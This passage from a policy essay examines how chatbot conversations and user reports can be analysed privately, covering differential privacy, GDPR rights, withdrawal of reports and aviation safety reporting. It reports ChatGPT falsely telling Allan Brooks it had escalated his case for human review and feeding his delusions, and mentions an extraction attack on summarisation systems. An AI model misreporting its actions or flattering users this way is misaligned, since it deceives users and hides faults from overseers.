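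The audit is good evidence that someone who only reads the summaries would struggle to identify a user, but it involved no tampering, so it can't show whether tampering would work. The dates give the objection some support. Anthropic's pilot with outside researchers began in February 2026 and used conversations from April and May, so people who helped write the questions could have known roughly what the questions were before the sampling ended. But random sampling protects most people even from a perfect attack. If a study includes one conversation in 1,000, any particular conversation has a 99.9% chance of being left out.

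### Summaries that quote people

A summary that quotes users can expose them even if nobody attacks the system. *CanaryBench* (Mehta, 2026) measured this with 3,000 invented conversations, many of which contained a planted detail such as a made-up email address. Software sorted the conversations into 54 groups and summarised each group by quoting examples. Of the 52 groups with planted details, 50 had a summary that revealed at least one.

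The risk to an individual was much smaller, since only 51 of 1,835 planted details appeared in a summary. But publishing the summaries would have exposed someone in almost every group.

Mehta then dropped groups with fewer than 25 conversations and automatically deleted anything that looked like an email address, phone number, postcode or planted phrase. No planted details remained, but this was an easy test because the software was set up to recognise them. It would have missed the lighthouse in Ilse's transcript. Dropping the small groups also cut the number of published groups from 54 to 32.

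Clio avoids the main problem by describing groups in new words, and a list of common keywords would avoid it too. But even a count can expose someone. Suppose an administrator publishes a running count of reports about caring for a parent. On Monday it is 11. That evening Ilse tells a neighbour that she has sent in a report, without saying what it was about, and on Tuesday the count is 12. If no other reports came in overnight, the neighbour now knows that Ilse's report was about caring for a parent.

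### Adding noise to a count

Differential privacy prevents this by adding a random amount, called noise, to what the administrator publishes. It limits how much one record can change the chance of any published result. In the usual definition, D and D′ are two pools that are identical except that one contains an extra record, and M is the procedure that turns a pool into a published result. For every set of possible results E:

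Pr[M(D) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ E] + δ

ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for failure. When δ is zero, adding Ilse's record can make a result at most 1.1 times as likely at an ε of 0.1, 2.7 times at an ε of 1, and 148 times at an ε of 5. The guarantee holds whatever else the neighbour knows, and it doesn't depend on a model recognising private information.

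For a count, the administrator can draw the noise from a distribution in which each step away from zero is e^ε times less likely than the last. With ε at 1, there is a 46% chance of adding nothing, a 17% chance of adding 1, and a 17% chance of subtracting 1. Larger changes are less likely.

If Ilse's report is in the pool, the true count is 12, and the administrator has a 46% chance of publishing 12. Without her report, the true count is 11, and the chance of publishing 12 is 17%. The first chance is about 2.7 times the second, which is the largest ratio the definition allows. A neighbour who initially thought her report was equally likely to be in the pool or not could therefore become at most 73% sure that it was.

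The administrator can't keep publishing the same count with fresh noise indefinitely, because anyone could average out the noise. Each release uses up part of a fixed privacy budget. Ten counts with an ε of 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1.

Differential privacy doesn't stop people from drawing general conclusions that apply to Ilse. If a study finds that most carers who ask for reassurance get flattered, the neighbour may guess that Ilse was flattered too, but could have made the same guess even if Ilse's conversation had never been in the pool.

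### What Google's systems gain and lose

Google researchers have applied this method to chatbot conversations in *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025). Their system groups conversations much as Clio does, but adds noise when it chooses the groups' centres and when it measures their sizes. A model then chooses up to five keywords from a fixed list of about 200 for each sampled conversation. Urania counts the keywords in each group, adds noise to the counts and keeps the keywords with the highest resulting counts.

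The model that writes the final description receives only those keywords, so a word like "lighthouse" can get from Ilse's conversation into the summary only if it's on the list. The system creates the list with differential privacy because an unusual keyword could otherwise identify someone.

Liu and colleagues tested Urania on a public collection of conversations. They compared its summaries with those of a simplified copy of Clio that added no noise, and measured how many of the copy's topics Urania also found. The table adds up the ε used at each stage:

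| Setting | Total ε | Topics found |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
| Very low privacy | 17 | 72% |
| Low privacy | 14 | 46% |
| Medium privacy | 8 | 27% |
| High privacy | 5 | 8% |

The number of groups also fell from about 3,700 at the weakest of the private settings to 300 at the strongest. This is a large loss, especially as an ε of 5 is still a fairly weak guarantee. The remaining descriptions read well, and a model used to compare them with the ordinary ones chose Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases. But good descriptions of common topics don't make up for the loss of rare topics. Liu and colleagues suspect that the grouping method systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, though they couldn't tell which.

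Even weak privacy settings can make extraction harder. *CLIOPATRA* ran its attack on a version of Urania with an ε of 25, and the share of correct answers fell from 100% to 48% with Claude models. With less noise, at an ε of 50, the share was 65% with Claude models and back to 100% with Qwen models. Too little noise can therefore give false reassurance.

A much larger pool can give both more detail and more privacy. Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses of LLM*, used Urania on 2.1 million Gemini conversations about making and editing images. They described about 800 groups, with titles such as "Transforming Photos into Artistic Oil Paintings", while keeping the total ε to at most 0.04.

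Random sampling probably helped protect privacy. If each conversation has a chance q of selection, and nobody knows which ones were selected, an ε for the sample becomes ln(1 + q(e^ε − 1)) for everyone who might have been in it. With one conversation in 1,000 selected, an ε of 3 falls to about 0.02. But the noise still kept Tucker-Ray and colleagues from precisely comparing the language people used in different kinds of request, and led them to leave out groups with fewer than 50 conversations.

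Urania protects people from readers of its summaries, but the company still holds the conversations. Google's later system is designed to hide them from the company too. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) explains that a user's device encrypts the data before uploading it and specifies which programs may process it. Those programs run inside sealed hardware that the operator can't look into. A model there sorts each upload into a category, and the system releases only noisy counts. The code is public, so outsiders can check what the approved programs do.

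Google has used the system to count the topics of recordings in its Recorder app. Lagzdin and Ramage (2025), in *Toward provably private insights into AI use*, say such counts can help developers identify failures. An operator might still learn something from the timing of the programs or the size of the encrypted files. If a count points to a failure, nobody at the company can open an upload to find out what went wrong.

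### When one person has many conversations

Tucker-Ray and colleagues protected each conversation separately, so their ε of 0.04 doesn't apply to everything one person said. Ilse talks to her chatbot most evenings and might have had 75 conversations in the 90 days their study covered. In the worst case, the ε values for those conversations add up to 3, which means a result could be 20 times as likely with her conversations in the pool as without them. The real risk may be far lower, but the guarantee is weakest for the people who talk to a chatbot most.

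The privacy guarantee would be much stronger if Ilse had kept everything in one long chat, because the whole chat would count as a single conversation and her ε would be 0.04.

An administrator can protect all of a user's conversations together by limiting how many each user contributes and adding enough noise to hide all of them. If the limit is ten, each count needs about ten times as much noise as it would to hide one conversation. At an ε of 1, the typical error in a count rises from about 1.4 to 14. A lower limit needs less noise but discards most of the heaviest users' conversations, and with them much of the evidence of how a relationship changed over months.

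Cheu and colleagues protected each upload from a device separately, and planned to let administrators protect all of a user's uploads over a period such as a week together. Google's slides for a 2026 talk, published by USENIX, list an ε of 1 per user for discovering categories, so the company seems to have made at least part of this change.

### A fault that 12 people see

Suppose that after an update, a companion chatbot starts telling a few long-term users that their families want to take it away from them. The fault appears in 12 people's conversations in a sample of 250,000. It could do real harm, and a developer would want to know about it.

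A minimum group size of 50 would hide a pattern found in only 12 conversations. If those 12 formed their own group, the system would drop it. More likely, they would be among 400 conversations about family arguments, and a two-sentence description of those would be unlikely to include something that happened in 3% of them. Anthropic also merges some groups that are too small to release, so one description may cover several different things. *Clio* says that the system is "not useful for identifying rare (but possibly very consequential) patterns".

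Noise would hide the fault too. Suppose the administrator publishes a count with a typical error of 14. If there are 12 real cases, the published number has a 16% chance of being zero or less, and if there are none, it has the same chance of being 12 or more. The administrator couldn't tell a serious fault from no fault.

The name of a category can also be private. If the system published "chatbot warned a lighthouse keeper's daughter about her family", the heading alone would expose Ilse, whatever number stood beside it. A system that discovers categories in the data therefore has to hide any that might come from one person. Chen, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *SHIP*, give a formula for the threshold, τ, that a category's noisy count has to pass:

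τ = 1 + σ × Φ⁻¹(1 − δ)

Here σ is the typical size of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula sets the threshold so that a category with only one person in it passes with probability δ. If σ is 5 and δ is one in 100,000, the threshold is about 22, and a fault with 12 cases would pass about 2% of the time.

A larger sample solves part of the problem. If the fault affects one conversation in 20,000, a sample of 5 million will contain about 250 cases, enough to pass either threshold. But no sample is large enough if only 12 people in the world have experienced the fault.

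Users with unusual relationships with an AI are easy to identify because there are so few of them, and faults that affect them are also the most likely to be missed. Suppose 5,000 of the 250,000 conversations are with companionship users. If 2% of them contain a certain fault, that is 100 conversations, enough to pass a minimum of 50. But if the fault takes a different form in each of three languages, and the system groups them separately, all three groups may fall below the minimum. A fault that affected 2% of the other 245,000 conversations would appear 4,900 times.

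### Ways to find rare faults

An administrator could lower the minimum for a few trusted staff, as Anthropic does in its safety work. That version of Clio has helped the company find networks of accounts misusing Claude. Staff could use something similar to look for harm to users, and they might find the 12 conversations. But the people in those conversations would have to rely on the company's access rules, and most would never know that someone had looked. The method seems justified for urgent dangers, but less so for ordinary research.

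Waiting is safer for privacy. If 12 new people experience the fault each month, the group will pass 50 in the fifth month. By the end of that month, about 60 people will have heard that their families want to separate them from their chatbot.

Chen and colleagues suggest another partial remedy. After their system finds the common categories, a language model uses its general knowledge to propose others that are likely to be missing. Since these categories don't come from anyone's conversation, the system can list them without exposing anybody. This would work for a fault that experts already worry about, such as encouraging users to stop taking their medication, but a model would be much less likely to propose an unexpected fault, such as one involving goblins.

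Once somebody has thought of the right question, the administrator can publish a single noisy count to answer it. With an ε of 1 and one conversation per user, a true count of 12 would come out between 9 and 15 about 97% of the time. False alarms would distort the count far more than the noise. A detector that wrongly flags 1% of the 250,000 conversations would add about 2,500 to the count, and the privacy rules would stop staff from reading any of them to check. A private count therefore works much better for faults that software can recognise almost perfectly, such as stray Thai characters, than for manipulation.

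For most rare faults, the best answer seems to be a separate channel for people who agree to let staff read their conversations. This channel needs no minimum group size, because each contributor has chosen to share her own conversation. Staff can use a good report to test the model without reading anyone else's chats. The channel still misses users who believe what the chatbot says about their families.

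When a detector flags a conversation, the app could reach some of these people by privately asking the user whether staff may read it, and telling the company nothing unless she agrees. If about 2,500 people got the question and one in ten said yes, staff would have some 250 conversations to read, with perhaps one real case among them. That is a lot of reading, and a badly worded question could frighten someone already attached to the chatbot. But asking users could reveal a fault that would never appear in a summary.

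An administrator that runs both the summaries and the reporting channel has to describe them separately. A promise that staff only see groups of 50 or more is true of the summaries but false of the reporting channel, and contributors need to know that before they submit a report.

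## How can contributors correct or withdraw what they gave?

A month after reporting that her chatbot flatters her, Ilse finds her old request for encouragement in its memory. The request might explain the praise, so she wants to tell the administrator. But if the administrator protected her privacy by removing every link between her and her report, it can't tell which report is hers.

### What a contributor may want

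Ilse wants to add context to a report that was accurate when she wrote it. She might also want to correct the date she gave for the update. She might dispute how a reviewer classified or summarised the report, for example as a complaint that the chatbot had supported her plan. She might want to withdraw it if her father objects to strangers reading about his illness. Or she might only want to know what the report led to.

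An administrator should handle each of these requests differently. If Ilse amends or adds to her report, it should keep the original and store the new text beside it with a date. What she wrote on the evening of the conversation is evidence, and a later version may be influenced by news she has read since. If she disputes a summary, she should have the final say on what she meant to report, but the reviewer should decide whether the model was at fault and can record her disagreement next to the finding. She shouldn't have to give a reason for withdrawing. Telling her the outcome doesn't change the record, but the administrator needs a way to reach her, or she needs a way to look it up.

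### Checking interpretations with contributors

Qualitative researchers often show participants a transcript or an interpretation of their interview and ask whether it is right, a practice known as member checking. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba, in *Naturalistic Inquiry* (1985), called it "the most crucial technique for establishing credibility". It could be particularly useful when software summarises the pooled reports, because often only the contributor can tell that a fluent summary has missed her point.

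The administrator can also estimate how often the summaries are wrong by picking reports at random and asking each contributor whether the summary is fair. If it picks 100 reports, all the contributors answer and 12 say no, then probably between 6% and 20% of all the summaries misdescribe the report. Complaints alone wouldn't give such an estimate, because most contributors will never check their summaries.

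Critics of member checking point out that participants may agree out of politeness or because they are tired of the subject, or change their account because they regret it. *Interviewee Transcript Review* (Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe, 2009) tracked the changes interviewees made to the transcripts of 51 interviews about Canadian health care. The interviewees' reviews added little to the transcripts' accuracy, and some interviewees removed valuable material.

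A deeper objection is that a finding about a group may be right even if its members don't recognise themselves in it. If an administrator concludes that companionship users tend to overlook flattery, many of those users will disagree, but their disagreement is hardly evidence against the conclusion. Likewise, a man who believes his chatbot has become conscious will dispute a summary saying that the chatbot claimed to be conscious after leading questions. Contributors can judge well whether a summary describes what they saw, but are much less reliable about what caused it.

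### Rights under European law

In the European Union, some of these requests are legal rights. EDPB's *Respect individuals' rights* lists eight rights that people have over their data under the GDPR, and notes that some don't apply in every situation. Four of them matter most to a contributor:

- Access lets Ilse get a copy of her data and learn how the administrator uses it.
- Rectification lets her correct inaccurate data and complete incomplete data, if necessary by adding a statement of her own.
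- Erasure lets her have data deleted in certain cases, such as when she withdraws her consent and the administrator has no other legal basis for keeping it.
- Objection lets her oppose a use based on legitimate interests. The administrator then has to stop unless it has compelling reasons that outweigh hers.

The administrator normally has a month to respond. It must also pass on a correction or deletion to everyone it sent the data to, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. This duty is important for a pool because its purpose is to send reports to developers.

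The law is less helpful to someone who disputes a classification. In *Nowak* (2017), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that an examiner's comments on an exam script are the candidate's personal data, but that candidates can't use the right to rectification to correct their wrong answers. By analogy, Ilse could probably ask to see a reviewer's notes on her report, but couldn't insist on a different classification.

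There are exceptions for research. An administrator can refuse to erase data if erasure would make the research impossible or seriously impair it, and EU countries can, on similar grounds, restrict people's rights to access their data, correct it or object to its use. Deleting one report out of 10,000 would rarely have that effect.

GDPR.eu's *Art. 11 GDPR Processing which does not require identification* sets out a more important limit. An administrator that no longer needs to know who its contributors are doesn't have to keep identifying details just to answer their requests. If it can show that it can't identify a contributor, her rights of access, rectification and erasure no longer apply unless she supplies information that lets it find her record. The right to object still formally applies, but in practice the administrator can't stop using a record it can't find.

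This rule protects privacy, but it can also be an excuse. An article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes a Croatian government app. The ministry responsible promised users their GDPR rights in the app's privacy policy, but it could answer any complaint by citing Article 11, because the app held nothing that clearly identified a particular user.

#### Proposed changes

The changes to EU data law described earlier, part of the Digital Omnibus package, would also affect these rights. Under the European Commission's November 2025 proposal, an organisation could refuse an access request, or charge for it, if it could show that the person was abusing the right for purposes unrelated to data protection. In *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package*, the law firm Kennedys expects this provision to be among the most contested parts of the package and thinks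 lawmakers will probably narrow it.

People do use access requests for other purposes, sometimes with good reason. Turki (2026), in *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, describes six Uber drivers who asked for their data to learn how the company's software matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. In 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered Uber to disclose much of it. According to a study for the European Trade Union Institute, such cases would be harder to win under the proposal. A user who requests her chat records to show that a chatbot harmed her could face the same obstacle. In the EDPB's *Digital Omnibus* (February 2026), the EU's data protection authorities supported clearer rules on abuse but objected to considering a person's purpose when deciding whether a request is abusive.

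The Commission also wants to let organisations restrict access, under safeguards, to data used for scientific research if providing access would be impossible, take disproportionate effort or seriously impair the research. Some members of the European Parliament want the law to confirm that training and testing AI can qualify as scientific research, while others want to exclude it (Wyber, 2026, *What Counts as Scientific Research?*). If it qualifies, a developer might be able to refuse Ilse a copy of a report that it was using to improve its model.

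EU governments have rejected the Commission's proposal that data shouldn't count as personal for an organisation that can't identify the people in it. Under that proposal, a developer that received reports without names might have owed the contributors none of these rights. The governments' position of October 2026 keeps the existing definition of personal data (White, *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*). It also keeps a right to object when companies train AI on personal data without consent (Rudl, 2026, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*). All of this could still change in the negotiations with Parliament.

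### Finding an anonymous report again

Suppose the administrator has deleted everything that connects Ilse to her report, and she then asks for its removal. The administrator has 300 reports about flattery and can't tell which is hers. She could identify it by describing the lighthouse, but her neighbour could do the same and might then get a copy of the report or have it deleted. If the lighthouse is still in the text, the report was never anonymous, because someone who knows Ilse could recognise her from it.

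Contributors cannot correct a report that nobody can trace to them. An administrator that wants to allow corrections has to keep some link between the report and the contributor, and decide who holds that link and for how long.

One option is to give the link to the contributor. When Ilse submits her report, the system shows her a random code that isn't connected to her name or account. Anyone who enters the code can add to the report or withdraw it. The administrator can store the code in a scrambled form that is practically impossible to reverse, so a thief who copied the database couldn't use it to open reports. Under Article 11, the code would be the extra information that restores Ilse's rights.

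The code has to be long. With six digits and 100,000 reports, a random guess would have a one-in-ten chance of opening somebody's report. With 12 characters drawn from 32 letters and digits, the chance is less than one in 11 trillion. If Ilse loses the code, nobody can find the report for her. A controlling partner might also find the code, so entering it shouldn't display the conversation.

Another option is a correction period. The administrator keeps Ilse's email address for, say, 30 days, so that it can ask her questions and she can change her mind. Then it deletes the address. Ilse doesn't have to keep anything safe, but 30 days may be too short for faults that develop slowly, and it would be too short for her if she found her old request on day 35.

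A trusted intermediary can keep the link between a contributor and her report for longer. Ilse sends her report to an outside body, which replaces her name with a number before passing it on. The developer can send questions about report 4,172, and the intermediary forwards them to Ilse without revealing who she is. The weak point is the list that matches names to numbers, which a thief could steal or a court could demand.

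| Design | How long Ilse can correct her report | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Secret code | As long as the report exists | She loses the code, or someone else finds it |
| Correction period | Until the deadline | She discovers the mistake too late |
| Intermediary | As long as the list exists | Someone obtains the list |

An intermediary could also combine the designs by keeping Ilse's address for 30 days, when a reviewer is most likely to have questions, and then deleting it and leaving her with the code. This seems the best choice for most reports. Contributors who would suffer most from exposure could give no address and rely on the code from the start.

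### How pilots report mistakes

American aviation has combined an intermediary with a correction period for half a century. In October 1974 a United Airlines crew had a dangerous incident, and the company shared the lesson only with its own staff. Two months later, TWA Flight 514 crashed in similar circumstances. The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to a regulator that could take away their licences, so since April 1976 the reports have gone to NASA. AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, cites the system's director, Linda Connell, as saying that the rules name NASA instead of an unspecified third party because pilots' trust depended on knowing who would receive their reports.

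NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* explains how the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) handles a report. An identification strip at the top of the form holds the reporter's name, address and telephone numbers. NASA stamps each report with the date and time of receipt, and two analysts screen it within five working days. If a report describes an urgent hazard, the analysts can send a warning, without identifying details, to whoever can fix the problem. They combine several reports of the same event into one record and choose some records for fuller analysis.

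At this stage an analyst may call the reporter to clarify something and add the answer to the record. NASA then removes the identifying details, returns the identification strip to the reporter and destroys the original report. The de-identified record goes into a public database.

The call-back lets NASA correct a report before making it anonymous. If a pilot writes that she misread a sign, an analyst can ask whether it was unlit or in the wrong place. Her answer might reveal a hazard at the airport rather than carelessness. The strip is the pilot's receipt. The FAA generally waives penalties for an accidental violation if she can use it to prove that she reported the violation to NASA within ten days. This protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes, and FAA rules also exclude them from NASA's promise to keep no record of the reporter's identity.

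The system has received more than two million reports, including 106,087 in 2023, so call-backs can work on a large scale if analysts choose whom to call. But it is much easier for NASA to ask reporters questions than for reporters to correct or withdraw their reports. Once NASA has returned the strip and the original no longer exists, it can't look up a pilot's report by her name. If she remembers something important a year later, she can send a new report, but the analysts may not connect it with the old one.

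Pilots also learn about results mostly as a group. By the end of 2023 NASA had sent 7,436 safety alerts, or about one for every 280 reports. It publishes lessons from other reports in a monthly newsletter. After an alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, for example, the airport promised to enlarge a painted "X" and move it closer to the runway. A pilot who had reported the markings could recognise her contribution without NASA contacting her.

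An administrator collecting reports about chatbots could copy the practice of calling reporters back and returning their identifying details. It would need to be more careful about how it contacts people. Pilots expect such calls, but Ilse may not want her father to answer one about her chatbot. Chatbot users also have no penalty to avoid by keeping a receipt, so fewer of them will keep one.

### What withdrawal can still reach

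If Ilse withdraws her report, the administrator can always stop using it for anything new, delete its own copy, and ask the developer to do the same. It is harder for the administrator to undo what it has already done with the report.

A published summary may have been copied, as the AOL searches were. Changing it can even expose a contributor who has just withdrawn her report, because a neighbour who knows of the withdrawal could see which published count falls by one. Leaving the old count alone and excluding her report from the next scheduled summary is safer, because many other reports will have been added and withdrawn by then. The administrator should, however, remove a quotation from its own website at once.

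If a developer uses Ilse's conversation as a test question, it can delete the question but probably not every result that depended on it. A new version's score would then come from 99 questions, while the old version's came from 100. If the developer kept the old version's score on each question, it can recalculate that total without Ilse's question so that the two scores cover the same questions. Using the invented family suggested earlier avoids most of the problem because that test contains nothing Ilse wrote.

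A contribution is hardest to withdraw once a model has been trained on it. Training adjusts billions of numbers in response to vast amounts of text, and no particular number contains Ilse's conversation. A developer could remove its influence completely by training the model again without it, but nobody would do that for one request. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposed dividing the training data among several separate models and combining their answers, so that only one model has to be retrained after a deletion. With 20 models, that means retraining on at most a twentieth of the data. Developers don't normally build large chatbots this way. Other methods try to remove a conversation's influence by adjusting the finished model, but it is difficult to verify that no trace remains.

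A developer can therefore promise Ilse only that her report will stay out of any training that starts after she withdraws it. The developer can make this promise more useful by waiting until a report's correction period is over before training on it. Under dynamic consent, contributors could also see which uses of their reports had already begun.

Withdrawals can distort trends too, because contributors have had more time to withdraw older reports. Suppose 300 people reported flattery in June and 250 in November. If 90 of the June contributors have withdrawn by December, the pool shows a rise from 210 to 250, although reports fell. The administrator can correct this by keeping a tally of withdrawn reports by the month they were submitted, without keeping their content. It should tell contributors about the tally before they submit anything.

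### When a court orders a company to keep deleted chats

In 2025 a court order overrode the choices of people who had deleted their ChatGPT conversations. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats within 30 days. The New York Times and other publishers were suing the company for copyright infringement, and on 13 May Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to preserve output that it would otherwise have deleted. Willison points out in *OpenAI slams court order to save all ChatGPT logs, including deleted chats* that this included temporary chats, which users had expected to disappear.

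The judge wanted to know whether deleted chats contained a disproportionate amount of evidence of infringement, according to MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025). If people who used ChatGPT to get round a newspaper's paywall were more likely to delete the conversation, selection bias would make the surviving chats understate the infringement.

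The order covered the free service and most individual subscriptions, but not the versions for large organisations and universities. OpenAI's *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) says the company stored the data separately, let only a small legal and security team see it, and appealed against the order.

OpenAI's duty to keep newly deleted chats ended on 26 September 2025. But the *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI's Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, required OpenAI to keep what it had already preserved, except for chats from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. OpenAI also had to continue preserving output from accounts linked to dozens of websites that the publishers had named. If someone in Ohio deleted a chat in June 2025, expecting it to be gone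 in July, OpenAI still had a copy in its legal archive that October.

Any pool of reports could become evidence in a lawsuit, especially if the reports describe harm, so an administrator shouldn't promise unconditional deletion. It can promise to delete a report unless the law requires keeping it, and to tell contributors if that happens, as far as the law allows. It can also keep less data. A court can't make an administrator preserve an email address deleted months before anyone sued, but deleting one once a lawsuit is likely may be illegal, so deletions have to follow a fixed schedule.

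### Allan Brooks's report

*Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis* (Adler, 2025) describes the case of Brooks, which Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, studied with Brooks's permission. For nearly a month in May 2025, ChatGPT encouraged Brooks to believe that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet and that the world's fate was in his hands. The transcripts are longer than the seven Harry Potter books combined. When Brooks realised what had happened, he tried to report this serious fault through the chatbot itself, writing that someone had to tell OpenAI immediately.

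ChatGPT replied that it would escalate the conversation to OpenAI for review. Brooks doubted this and asked whether it was true. ChatGPT assured him that his distress had automatically triggered an internal alert and that it had itself triggered another manually. A few hours later he asked about the report's status, and it answered that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

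None of this had any basis. OpenAI confirmed to Adler that ChatGPT can't start a human review and can't see whether automatic systems have flagged a conversation. A less suspicious user would have believed that staff were investigating and stopped there, so OpenAI would have received no report.

Brooks then wrote to OpenAI's support team, described severe psychological harm and offered the full transcripts. After some automated messages, he got a reply with instructions for changing what ChatGPT called him and what it remembered about him. He objected that his complaint wasn't about personalisation and asked for the safety or legal team. The next reply was a general explanation of why chatbots make mistakes, with advice to give bad answers a thumbs-down. He tried again with files of excerpts and still got no sign that anyone had understood.

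Adler recommends giving a chatbot an up-to-date list of what it can do and testing whether it describes its abilities honestly. A chatbot without a reporting function should tell users so and direct them to the proper form. If a chatbot does have one, the reporting system should send the acknowledgement separately from the model's own text. The acknowledgement should include a code that users can check on the company's website, so that they can detect a code the model invented.

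A reliable acknowledgement has to state what arrived and when, whether a person has read it, what will happen next, and how to change or withdraw it. Ilse's might read:

> We received your report, which contains one conversation of 46 messages and your note, at 21:14 on 12 June. A member of staff will read it by 19 June. Your code is K7QM-3XTP-9RWD. You can use it on our reports page to see what has happened to your report, add to it or withdraw it. We will delete your email address on 12 July, and after that we can find your report only if you have the code. If you withdraw your report, we will stop using it, but we cannot recall summaries we have already published.

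Someone who reports a crisis may not be able to wait a week, so the acknowledgement should also tell them how to get help immediately and state that the reporting channel is not an emergency service.

After reading the report, a member of staff should send a second message that summarises it in a sentence, and ask whether the summary is right. Brooks had to infer from two irrelevant answers that OpenAI had misunderstood him. If OpenAI had written "You are reporting that you would like to change ChatGPT's personality" in its first reply, he could have corrected the mistake that day.

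## Who should hold the reports, and what must developers do with them?

OpenAI could have fully understood Brooks's report and still done nothing about it. A report's effect depends on who holds it and whether anyone has a duty to act on it. Developers, client organisations and outside bodies such as charities, universities and regulators have different strengths as administrators of these reports.

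| | Developer | Client organisation | Outside body |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the system | Knows about every update and can search its logs | Knows how its own staff use the product | Knows little beyond the reports |
| Power to fix a fault | Can change the model | Can warn staff, press the supplier or stop using the product | Can apply public or legal pressure |
| Independence | Weak, because it investigates itself | Moderate, because it chose the product | Strong, unless it needs the developer's data or money |
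| Money | Plenty, but safety competes with other work | Depends on how much the product matters to it | Often short-term grants |
| Contributors' trust | Low if people expect a cover-up | Low if staff fear blame | Potentially high, but it has to earn it |

The developer's great advantage is speed. OpenAI began withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update four days after the rollout started, which no outside body could have done. But a developer also decides what counts as a fault. In their proposal for aggregated individual reporting, Dai and colleagues warn that a developer may unintentionally narrow the scope of reporting. If a form offers only "inaccurate", "offensive" and "unhelpful", Ilse has no option for reporting an answer that was too kind.

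### Doctors' reports on AI scribes

A hospital has good reason to collect reports about its software, because the software's mistakes can harm patients. Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, studied a large US hospital system whose doctors could use an AI scribe to write up their appointments and could comment on any of its notes in the app. Between June 2024 and October 2025, 470 doctors used the main product in 50,123 appointments and left 467 written comments, fewer than one per 100 appointments.

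The researchers used software to group the comments by meaning, set aside 77 that weren't about safety, and grouped the other 390 again. The largest group, with 72 comments, was about medication. Doctors reported misspelt drug names, wrong doses and vague instructions for coming off a drug gradually. Other comments described notes that recorded diseases the patient didn't have, or confused the patient's history with a carer's.

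A group of 67 comments about sleep medicine was almost as large, but it seems to reflect one specialist who wrote a lot of feedback. Only 55 doctors commented, and one of them wrote 151 comments. The scribe may therefore be no worse at sleep medicine than at anything else. Doctors can also correct a mistake without reporting it, so Dai and colleagues treat the comments as signs that these problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are.

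Unlike an outside charity, a hospital knows how many appointments there were, so it could estimate the error rate by asking doctors to check the notes from a random sample of them. It can also ask what works, which it needs to know as well as the complaints when deciding whether to keep a scribe. The researchers analysed 428 survey responses from 279 doctors, most of whom used other companies' scribes. Some praised the scribes for preventing typing mistakes and letting them concentrate on the patient.

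The hospital can tell its doctors right away to double-check every dose, but only the supplier can fix the scribe. The hospital has more influence over the supplier than a single user like Ilse does, because it is a large customer and has other suppliers to choose from. Its interests are mixed, though, since it chose the product and probably hopes to save money or time with it. Some doctors may also hesitate to tell their employer about a wrong dose they nearly signed off. All this feedback came from clinicians, although a patient may be the first to notice that her records list a disease she has never had.

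### Mozilla's study of YouTube

In 2020 and 2021 Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, studied YouTube's recommendations with the help of volunteers. They installed a browser extension called RegretsReporter and reported videos they regretted seeing. According to Dai and colleagues, Mozilla found that YouTube's algorithm was responsible for a disproportionate share of these videos and that people who didn't speak English were affected most. Some of the videos broke YouTube's own rules.

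YouTube responded publicly but never said whether it had changed its algorithm because of the reports, so nobody outside the company can tell what they achieved. An outside body can publish findings that a developer would rather hide, but it has to keep collecting reports to check whether a fix has worked.

Running an outside body takes money, and many outside projects depend on grants from foundations. UberCheats, a browser extension for checking couriers' pay, no longer exists. A developer could fund the outside body instead, but it could stop paying when it disliked the findings. A fixed levy on all large developers would be safer, provided that none of them could change the amount.

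Outside bodies are most effective when they can enlist somebody with power over the company. FairFare, which collects data on ride-hailing drivers' pay, has helped drivers organise and directly influenced legislation. A regulator already has that power, but contributors may trust it less, as American pilots did before NASA took over their reports. Chatbot users rarely risk a penalty, so they may be more willing than pilots were to report to a regulator, as long as it doesn't pass their conversations to the police.

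### Studying a company's data with its permission

Outside researchers can learn much more when a developer helps them. Anthropic's 2026 pilot with three research groups used logs instead of users' reports, but it is a good test of how independent anyone can be while relying on a developer's data.

Anthropic (2026) describes the groups' studies. Stanford University's Social and Language Technologies Lab studied how people work with Claude and where the collaboration breaks down, and found that in more than half of the conversations, people gave Claude a task that affects others or is hard to undo. The Human Information Processing Lab at Oxford studied how people's feelings relate to Claude's behaviour. In its early results, people tended to be more positive when Claude was warm and to push back when it refused or disagreed. METR, a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI, compared the actual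 time spent on programming tasks to Claude's estimates of how long they would have taken without AI. Its early results suggest that newer models save more time. Only Stanford's report was complete when Anthropic published this account in August.

According to Anthropic's appendix, each group had its own sample of about 250,000 conversations. Stanford and Oxford studied ordinary chats, and METR studied Claude Code sessions. Anthropic included only users on free or paid individual plans, leaving out Team and Enterprise customers and API users. METR's sample was also limited to people who had let Anthropic use their data to improve its models. Readers can therefore learn little from the results about programmers whose employers provide Claude, although those programmers matter a great deal to any estimate of how much time Claude saves.

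Anthropic ran the analysis on its own servers, paid for it and checked every cluster summary before giving it to the researchers. In each study it removed or edited between 1.8% and 3.3% of the summaries, and told the researchers why. It kept most findings about misuse but removed descriptions of how people had bypassed its safeguards. It also removed all the answers to one of Oxford's questions, because it strongly suspected that bad wording had made them misleading.

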